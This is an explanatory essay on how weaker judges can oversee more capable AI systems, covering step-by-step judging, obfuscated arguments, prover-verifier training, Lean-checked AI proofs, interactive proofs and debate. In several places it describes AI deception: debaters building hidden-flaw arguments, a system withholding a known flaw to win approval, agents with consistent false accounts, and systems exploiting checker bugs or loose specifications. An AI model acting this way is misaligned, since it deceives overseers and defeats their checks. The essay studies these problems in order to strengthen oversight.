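The judge would need to be about 99.5 percent accurate on each step to get all 20 steps right 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a judge checks each of an argument's 20 steps independently, is right about each step 95 percent of the time, and accepts the argument only if every step passes. A sound argument passes 36 percent of the time. An argument with one bad step passes only if the judge misses that step and approves the other 19, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2 percent. Acceptance is strong evidence, since it is 19 times as likely for a sound argument as for a flawed one, but the judge rejects nearly two-thirds of sound arguments.

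Repetition largely solves this problem as long as the judges' mistakes are independent. In the table, the majority decides each step.

| Judges per step | Step judged correctly | Sound argument accepted | Argument with one bad step accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 36% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.1% |

Giving the judge a second argument also helps. If a system offers two separate 20-step arguments for the same conclusion and only one needs to be accepted, the chance of accepting a true conclusion with a single judge per step rises from 36 to 59 percent. This works only if the two arguments don't share a doubtful premise.

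As with the panel of 101 judges, adding judges makes a shared mistake worse. Suppose the bad step is the one that combines the others, and 70 percent of judges mistake it for a simpler, valid step. The flawed argument then passes 26 percent of the time with one judge per step and 82 percent of the time with five, partly because five judges together rarely reject it by accident at another step.

Splitting the steps further also raises the accuracy the judge needs on each one. If each of the 20 steps becomes five smaller ones, the judge has to be right 99 percent of the time on each, instead of 95, to do as well as before. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a human judge with limited attention. Every extra check gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim and leaves less effort for the other checks. Splitting a check is therefore worthwhile only if the smaller checks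 are easy enough to make up for this.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested decomposition with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims backed by short quotes. A second expert added quotes against it.

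Each judge saw a single step, without the review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments across 49 claims, 24 of them true.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When other judges assessed the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the best way of combining their verdicts accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. As in the 20-step example, acceptance was strong evidence that a claim was true, but most true claims were not accepted. If the same acceptance rate per step held for longer arguments, a sound 20-step argument would pass less than 2 percent of the time.

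Even this result depends on choices the researchers made after seeing the data. They chose how to merge several people's estimates for a step and how high the merged estimate had to be. The best settings classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. When they used the median estimate and required it to exceed 75 percent, the figure fell to 55 percent, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. A simpler version, with quotes but no subclaims, scored 65 percent at its best, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level of splitting helped.

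This instability arose partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also usually rated even false claims as more likely true than false. Because a single step below the pass mark fails the whole argument, a small change in that mark altered many verdicts.

Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and the judges didn't notice that together they failed to establish the claim.

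Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear but no short quote did, so splitting removed the context needed to understand the words.

Ought lists several limits of the experiment, including that its own staff wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and that many steps were still complicated. Better instructions and smaller steps might have reduced the disagreement, but they might not have helped with the Chinese ban, where the mistake was in how the parts fit together.

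### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Anyone who had read the whole review could have pointed to the bad step in these arguments. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a harder case called an obfuscated argument, which reaches a false conclusion through many plausible steps. Nobody can identify the wrong step, and the system that produced the argument may not be able to either.

Suppose a system argues that 10,403 is prime. The argument has 26 steps, one for each prime up to the square root of 10,403: 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 101. If all 26 steps are true, the number is prime. The first 25 are true, but the last is false because 101 × 103 = 10,403. A judge who checks five steps at random has only a 19 percent chance of finding the false one.

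Here the judge can check all 26, but Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests can prove that a number like this isn't prime without revealing what divides it. A critic can therefore be certain that some step is false but have no practical way to find it, and a judge who samples the steps will see only true ones.

Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because finding divisors is known to be much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their experiments with people debating physics questions, where dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments on every question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends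 the subclaim in the same way. If the answer is wrong, some of these subclaims will be false, but the debater never has to know which.

Judges can't protect themselves by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. A critic can always reply that some step might contain a mistake. In an argument with 100 steps that all have to hold, the conclusion is 99 percent certain if each step is 99.99 percent certain, but only 37 percent certain if each step is 99 percent certain. A judge who examines a few steps and finds nothing wrong can barely tell these two cases apart.

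Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be supported by such an argument. An expert can be rightly confident because of long experience and concepts a layperson lacks, but unable to write out the case in steps a layperson could check.

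*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI system's own computation is short, the version a person can judge may be too long for the system to write out, like the first-order proof about Boolos's dominoes. Researchers have since designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments.

### Recent tests with human and AI judges

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts. The model answered the parts, people handled the roughly one-fifth of them on which it was least confident, and the model then combined all the answers. The researchers used this method only on questions where the model was unsure of its overall answer.

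Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that require searching, but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The participants were not scientists, and only about 15 questions came from that set, so a few answers account for the whole drop.

Splitting made no difference on three tests of whether an AI system was being deceptive, because the subquestions didn't cover deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subquestions about gardening. People could answer all of them well without considering whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

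In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 3,957 questions and 416 people. Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers where its confidence was high. People reviewed these answers, answered the remaining parts and checked the combined result. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer was taken as the final answer.

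| Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with split questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Despite the overall gain, people caught fewer of Gemini's mistakes, which is where an overseer is needed most. They agreed with Gemini more often when it was right, but they recognised 84.9 percent of unsafe plans by AI agents, down from 89.7 percent without help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the method caused these changes, but they report a likely mechanism. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people were mostly approving its work. The assumption of independence in the 20-step calculation also fails here, because one model wrote the split and most of the answers.

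AI judges, too, have trouble putting the parts together. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with conflicting evidence. The judges could report the conflict, but often picked a side instead. The researchers then had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. Across four sets of results, this corrected 88 of 193 overconfident verdicts. In one count, it removed 17 unjustified verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict. The judge had become more likely to report conflicts without getting better at recognising them.

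Reasoning in steps may not help a judge if the material is misleading. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired AI judges of four sizes with AI agents of four sizes and asked the judges to detect deception in the agents' records. The judges' accuracy fell as the agents became more capable. Letting the judges reason step by step didn't reliably help, because the agents' false accounts were consistent from one step to the next.

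Splitting can also leave the hardest part of a task untouched. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested AI models of very different sizes on five tasks, but could split only four of them into simple choices. Small models did about as well as large ones on those four. The fifth task was to name an unlabelled shape from its description, and scores ranged from 67 percent for the smallest model to 100 percent for two of the most capable. The four easy tasks also depended on names that a person had already supplied. Similarly, a weak judge may do well on the parts of an argument only because someone more capable decided how to divide it.

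### Training systems to write checkable solutions

How well a weaker judge can check a series of steps depends partly on how the system writes them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took written reasoning from 12 AI models, cut it off at various points, and gave it to much weaker models to finish. If the weaker models reached the right answer, the reasoning probably included the steps they needed.

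The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this test. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness to weaker models was −0.39, so more accurate models tended to leave out more. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate models, and it came first.

The researchers also asked weak models to judge whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, these judges did better with the kind of reasoning that had helped weak models finish problems. In science, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reasoning's length. A judge can redo a calculation from the written steps, but can't work out a missing fact about chemistry from them.

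Developers can train systems to show their steps more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on school mathematics with rewards only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

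The researchers then turned the training into a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

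Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge, even though no person took part in the training. The wrong solutions also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues say that this part of the human test had design flaws. The game worked with verifiers roughly 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by the computing power used to train them. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor, while a verifier of the same size led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. These results suggest that a judge can be too weak or too strong to teach a system to write clearly, though less suitable training settings could also explain both failures.

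Training for clarity also made the prover less accurate. The prover trained in the game solved about 60 percent of the problems, while the one trained only for correct answers solved about 80 percent. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. On a similar set of problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver's own and 22.3 percent for a model trained in the original kind of game. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

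### Whether the checkable argument is the real reasoning

A translated solution need not describe how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the original, even if the reasoning is completely different. Similarly, iterated amplification splits problems only to produce training examples, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained system to reach its answers differently. An honest expert who knows something from experience may also have to construct a separate argument for a listener who lacks that experience.

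In mathematics, it hardly matters how an author came to believe a theorem, because the theorem is true if every step of its proof follows. Zhang and colleagues build their method on checking steps in this way, which they call verifiability without transparency.

Arguments from evidence are different, because one further fact can overturn the conclusion even when every step is correct. Suppose a system recommends one of the two transit designs because it is cheaper, runs more often and serves more people, and the judge confirms each point. But the system also worked out that one of that design's tunnels would flood, and left this out because judges usually approve the cheaper design. Only the system's original reasoning would reveal the problem, and a translation that is easy to check gives the judge no reason to look for it.

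Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving a system's reasoning as it is and training a second model to write a clear version, partly because training the original reasoning to look good might teach the system to hide its intentions. Developers who keep both versions can have overseers check the steps of the clear version and search the original for anything the clear version omits. That search is easiest when the original is readable, but in the study by Roytburg and colleagues, the most accurate model's reasoning was among the least useful to weaker readers.

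## Verifying a result without understanding how it was reached

A judge can sometimes confirm an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, concerned functions that move points around in space using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that such a function is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space, has the same nonzero value everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample, found by a language model, that fits into a single social media post. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several different points to the same place, so it isn't reversible. To check this, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and put those points into the function.

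Most claims are harder to verify. No single example can show that a problem has no fast solution, or that a rule holds for all numbers. Such claims need a proof, which may be too long or strange for the judge to follow.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Anthropic and OpenAI both use one called Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, but Lean requires every one. A person or an AI system can write the proof by any method. A small, fixed part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

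Slides by Leo de Moura, who created Lean, use Euclid's proof that for every whole number *n* there is a larger prime. Write *n*! for the product of all the numbers from 1 to *n*:

1. Let *p* be a prime that divides *n*! + 1.
2. Suppose *p* is not larger than *n*. Then *p* is one of the numbers multiplied together in *n*!, so it divides *n*!.
3. Since *p* divides both *n*! and *n*! + 1, it divides the difference, which is 1.
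4. So *p* is 1. But every prime is at least 2, so the supposition in step 2 was wrong.

Someone who has never seen the notation *n*! can still rely on the theorem once Lean has accepted the proof. If the proof's author had defined *n*! wrongly, either a step would have failed or the proof would still have established the same theorem. A wrong definition of "prime" is more serious, because if the author had defined a prime as any whole number above 1, Lean would have accepted a proof of something trivial.

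The proof checker's kernel is the same for every theorem, so experts can examine it once and then use it on proofs none of them could follow. It could still contain a bug, and an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might find and exploit it. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, because the same exploit would have to work on both.

Until recently, few people wrote such proofs because the work took so long. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put a 166-page OpenAI paper into Lean, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. This compares people's working hours with elapsed time, but the difference would still be enormous after a large correction.

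### VP ≠ VNP and the four-dimensional spheres

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* introduces the problem with a square of four numbers, or matrix, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*. Its determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a larger matrix, but Valiant conjectured that none exist for the permanent.

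Anthropic's model proved that any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for an *n* × *n* matrix, where *c* is some positive constant. As Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) points out, this is more than any polynomial. The reason is that a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰, equals 2^(10 × log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes 10 × log *n* or any other fixed multiple of log *n*.

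The proof passed Lean and a second, independently written checker, nanoda. At that point, according to Anthropic's notes, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." People therefore knew the conjecture was true before any of them had worked through the argument.

On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as a four-dimensional sphere can be smoothly transformed into that sphere. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be transformed into the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

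The papers run to about 465 pages. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Lean proof covers their central claim, that the conjecture is false, but uses a different argument. The Lean proof does not cover their other results, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres. Someone who can't follow the topology can therefore rely on Lean for the claim that an exotic sphere exists, but needs a topologist to check the claim that there are infinitely many.

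### What people still have to understand

For any theorem that Lean has accepted, people must be able to confirm three things:

- The formal statement expresses the claim they care about.
- Every definition that the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, means what they think it means.
- The proof assumes nothing beyond the accepted axioms and leaves no gaps. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and it marks a missing step with the keyword "sorry".

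They can ignore everything else, including any definition that appears only inside the proof. The part they can ignore can be nearly all of the work. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, the only Lean that people at Anthropic wrote was the theorem's one-line statement. Claude's agents proved about 30,300 other theorems along the way.

| Result | What people have to understand | What they can leave to the checker |
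|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Whole numbers, powers and a one-line statement | Thousands of intermediate theorems |
| VP ≠ VNP | The permanent, which calculations count and how to measure their length | The methods that rule out every short calculation |
| Exotic spheres | Smooth four-dimensional spaces and what makes two of them equivalent | The methods that show two spaces are not equivalent |

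Some mistakes in the statement are easier to notice than others. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept no proof of it. But if a typo requires *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement is trivially true because no such *n* exists. Lean will then accept a proof of a few lines, and it will look as if the theorem has been proved.

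Lean's conventions can also mislead. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects.

A proof assistant doesn't always remove a stage gap. The judge no longer has to follow the proof, but the statement being proved may contain an idea that the judge doesn't have. Most adults can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but fewer could tell whether a formal definition of a smooth four-dimensional space was correct. Someone who read "smooth" in its everyday sense might not notice the misunderstanding.

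People also have to know what the statement doesn't imply. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity explains that calculations that use only addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computer programs, so a limit on them needn't apply to programs in general.

### A correct theorem beside a different argument

AI systems usually publish a paper along with the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean does not necessarily check the argument in the accompanying paper.

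The chatbot GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and wrote a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the chatbot's version might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

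The same thing happened on a much larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in its paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean files is weaker because it needs five more. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean files prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors say that Lean gives no assurance about the paper's own argument, though they don't claim that the argument is wrong or dispute the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

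A mismatch between the proof in a paper and the proof checked in Lean is harmless to someone who only needs the final theorem. It matters to an engineer who uses a bound from the middle of the paper, or to a mathematician who learns a technique from it, because Lean may never have checked that part.

Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because working out what ambiguous language means is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But people can still compare a single short statement with its Lean version, which is the comparison an overseer most needs.

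### The objection that solving is not understanding

Some mathematicians object that a verified solution is not the same as understanding. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof.

The same objection applies to new theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a group of mathematicians who had advised OpenAI. They called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding", and said that mathematicians must also be able to ask their own questions.

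There was a Lean proof, but Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and the main construction was unlike anything she had expected.

Three weeks later, she was giving talks about it. With several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she had traced the innovation to a new kind of code and prepared an explanation for other specialists. This effort was probably easier to justify because the Lean proof had already established that the conjecture was true. Some of the other results had no Lean proof, and one on the Hodge conjecture was retracted because of a sign error.

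This objection is about the purpose of mathematics, but an overseer often has a narrower purpose. An overseer deciding whether to accept a theorem needs to know whether it is true, and Lean can establish that by itself. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, one of the blog's two writers says he no longer feels much need to read proofs, since Lean has verified most of the new theorems. He argues that people read proofs mainly to learn techniques for proving other theorems, and that they can now ask a chatbot to adapt the old proof.

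Checking a proof in Lean works as long as people know which theorem to ask for. An overseer who doesn't understand why a result holds will find it harder to see where else it applies, which assumptions matter in practice, or whether a different question would have been more useful. Lean can't check whether a question was worth asking, and the system will increasingly choose the questions as well as answer them.

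### Software that meets its specification

Proof assistants can also check software. The statement to be proved is then a specification, a formal description of what the program must do or must never do.

Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program's output is correct. A program that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the specification.

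Cook also mentions using formal proofs to show that a set of security policies is consistent. Such a proof wouldn't show that the policies keep intruders out, since a single rule that lets everyone in is consistent.

Writing a complete specification is harder than it looks. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. An AI system trained to satisfy specifications has a strong incentive to find omissions like this, and its proof that the program meets the specification will still be valid.

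Some specifications also simplify the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules, as Quanta Magazine notes. The 2026 theorem is about the equations, so it doesn't show that water in a pipe could behave the same way.

### Soundness and completeness

Sometimes there is no complete formal proof, but the judge can still ask questions that a false claim is likely to fail. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A prover, who may be far more capable than the judge, makes a claim. The judge, usually called the verifier, tests it with questions that the prover can't predict. A good procedure has two properties:

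- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the judge accepts it with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does.
- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the judge accepts it with high probability.

Rejecting everything would be perfectly sound, and accepting everything would be perfectly complete, so a procedure is useful only if it has both.

Suppose a system multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 100 rows and 100 columns, and claims that the product is *C*. Repeating the work by the usual method takes a million multiplications. Instead, the judge can fill a column *r* with 100 random zeros and ones and check whether

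*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about 30,000 simple operations. If *C* is correct, the two sides always match. If even one number in *C* is wrong, they differ at least half the time. After ten such checks, each with a new random column, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. The system can't tailor *C* to the test, because it must provide *C* before the judge chooses *r*.

In the standard theory, the judge never makes a mistake in carrying out a check. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every mistake lets the false claim through, so its chance of passing is at most

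1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person's mistakes can also cause true claims to be rejected. If the system answers adequately with probability at least *a* each time, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

In one example, a person with limited time checks a claimed product of two matrices, either by multiplying them directly or by doing five random checks. The aim is to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones. Direct multiplication would be conclusive if the person made no mistakes, but at the assumed error rate it can only guarantee a false acceptance rate of at most 6.2 percent. The five checks lower that limit to 3.3 percent and still accept at least 91 percent of true claims. These results depend on how hard each task is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When they halve the assumed mental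 load of direct multiplication, it also meets both targets.

### Three hundred checks of a conference schedule

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI system produces a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the discussion starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant times with the original records. Persuasive explanations don't help the system, because the organiser relies on the records.

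Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. Each random check misses the violation 99 percent of the time. The chance that the schedule passes *n* checks is 0.99ⁿ, and the organiser wants it to be at most 5 percent:

*n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the organiser needs 299 checks, about three times the number of requirements, because the organiser picks from the full list every time and often repeats a check. Going through the list once would take only 100 checks and leave no doubt, so random checking is a poor method for a short list. It becomes efficient when a false claim is likely to fail in many places. If 10 of the 100 requirements were violated, 29 random checks would be enough, and if half were, 5 would be. The matrix test is powerful for the same reason, since a single wrong number affects half of the possible questions.

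Human error greatly weakens the guarantee in the schedule example. If the organiser does each check correctly 99 percent of the time, the number of checks required rises only slightly, from 299 to 302. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule with no conflicts falls to 0.99³⁰², or about 5 percent, even if the system always answers well. To accept at least 90 percent of good schedules, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks. In practice, an organiser would look again before rejecting a schedule, which should save most of the good ones. The second look is then part of the check, so the organiser has to allow for the chance of wrongly dismissing a real conflict.

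The organiser may also want to check anything that looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as a fixed share of the checks is random. If each check has an even chance of being random and the targeted checks never find anything, the organiser needs 598 passed checks instead of 299. Without the random share, a clever system could lead the organiser away from the conflict by making other parts of the schedule look more suspicious.

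Even with a 5 percent limit on false acceptance, the chance that an accepted schedule is right also depends on how often the system is right, so it can be lower than 95 percent. If only 1 in 100 of the system's schedules were free of conflicts, the organiser could accept about five bad schedules for every good one.

### Moral, strategic and policy questions

All these methods need a claim that is either true or false and a test that a false claim will probably fail. Zhang and colleagues build the first condition into their model and leave users of the method to justify the second. In their simulations, which lacked a justified test, one language model questioned another about difficult exam problems and accepted or rejected its answers. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

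Moral arguments can be put into formal language, but people would then disagree about the premises instead. Anna, for example, promised to keep a secret for Ben, the bus driver with blackouts. Each of the rival principles in her case could serve as a premise, so Lean could verify a proof that she should report him or a proof that she should say nothing, depending on the premise used. The judge still has to choose between the premises, and someone at a lower stage is likely to misread that step.

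Formalising the argument has some value. It forces the system to state every premise, so it can't rely on an unstated coordinating rule. A judge who rejects one premise doesn't need to examine the rest.

Strategic and policy questions contain many claims that are true or false, such as a forecast of how many people will use a new railway, but the evidence may arrive only after the decision. A city that builds one of two transit systems will never see how the other would have worked. A single outcome is a poor test of the advice because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. To distinguish an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is guessing between two options, a judge needs about 40 independent outcomes. Few governments make 40 comparable decisions as large as choosing a transit system. A decision to give an AI system control of something important may also be hard to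 reverse after the first failure.

Even a complete record of what happened would not settle every policy question. Two people may agree on how much a railway cost and how many people used it but still disagree about whether it was worth building.

### Predictions, consistency and known answers

When the final outcome comes too late, a judge can ask for predictions that can be checked sooner. A system that recommends a transit design should be able to forecast construction costs over the next six months and passenger numbers on the first section. The judge should choose what the system predicts, because the system could choose easy questions. Accurate forecasts are good evidence that the system understands the facts behind its recommendation. They are much weaker evidence that it understands effects decades away, and no evidence that it weighs those effects as the public would, since a system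 with bad aims would also need accurate forecasts.

A judge can test a system's consistency without knowing any outcomes. If the system gives a construction project a 70 percent chance of finishing on time and, in another conversation, a 50 percent chance of finishing late, the judge can tell that at least one number is wrong without knowing anything about construction. The judge can test moral judgments in a similar way, by describing the same protest twice, once with a left-wing group and once with a right-wing group, and checking whether the system's verdict changes.

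In the language of interactive proofs, consistency tests can be complete but are not sound. A careful and honest system should pass, but so can one that is consistently wrong. For example, a system that always put the earlier promise first would give consistent advice to Anna and everyone like her. These tests are therefore much more useful for rejecting bad reasoning than for accepting good reasoning. They also become easier to pass as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems' values improve.

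The judge can also mix in questions with known answers. A system that gets 5 percent of such questions wrong has less than a 5 percent chance of answering 59 of them correctly in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. A run of 59 correct answers is therefore good evidence that the system's error rate is below 5 percent on questions of that kind. It is evidence about other questions only if the system can't tell which questions are tests and the test questions resemble the others.

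The second condition is hard to meet for the questions that matter most. Past policy decisions have known outcomes, but the system has probably read about them. The moral cases with the most widely accepted answers are mostly easy ones, such as whether slavery was wrong. Failing them should disqualify a system, but passing them is weak evidence of how it will handle a case like Anna's.

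## Debate before a judge who understands less than the debaters

A judge who checks a claim alone may spend most of their effort on parts that contain no mistake. The organiser who tested a conference schedule at random needed 299 checks, but one would have been enough if a rival system had pointed to the conflict. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to point out mistakes, because it wins if the judge sides with it. The judge no longer has to search for the mistake, but still has to recognise it.

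### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with a human judge:

1. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave more true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

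After training, a user can take a system's first answer and skip the debate.

Suppose someone asks two systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person now only has to judge that last claim, and neither system had to list everything in favour of either place.

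A system that changes its argument loses. If the first system had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, the second should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to one line of argument. If each of six statements had ten possible versions, there would be a million possible debates, but the judge reads only one. That debate is good evidence about the rest if both systems choose their best replies. Similarly, an amateur can compare two Go professionals by watching a game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

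The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named 59.4 percent of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy was 88.9 percent if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer. The judge's only disadvantage was that it saw fewer pixels than the debaters, and neither debater could show it a false one.

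### What a limited judge can decide in theory

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program *H* that has a limited number of steps. The limit is a polynomial in the length of the question *q*. A true claim is one for which the first debater can always win:

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

The first debater can always win if it has an opening statement and then a response to whatever the opponent says in each round, so that the judge accepts in the end. With enough rounds, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

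Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question far too large to work through. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose a debater claims 169. The debater must also say how many are below 500, which fixes the number claimed for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater divides it again, and after ten rounds one number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. For a range of a trillion numbers, 40 rounds would be enough.

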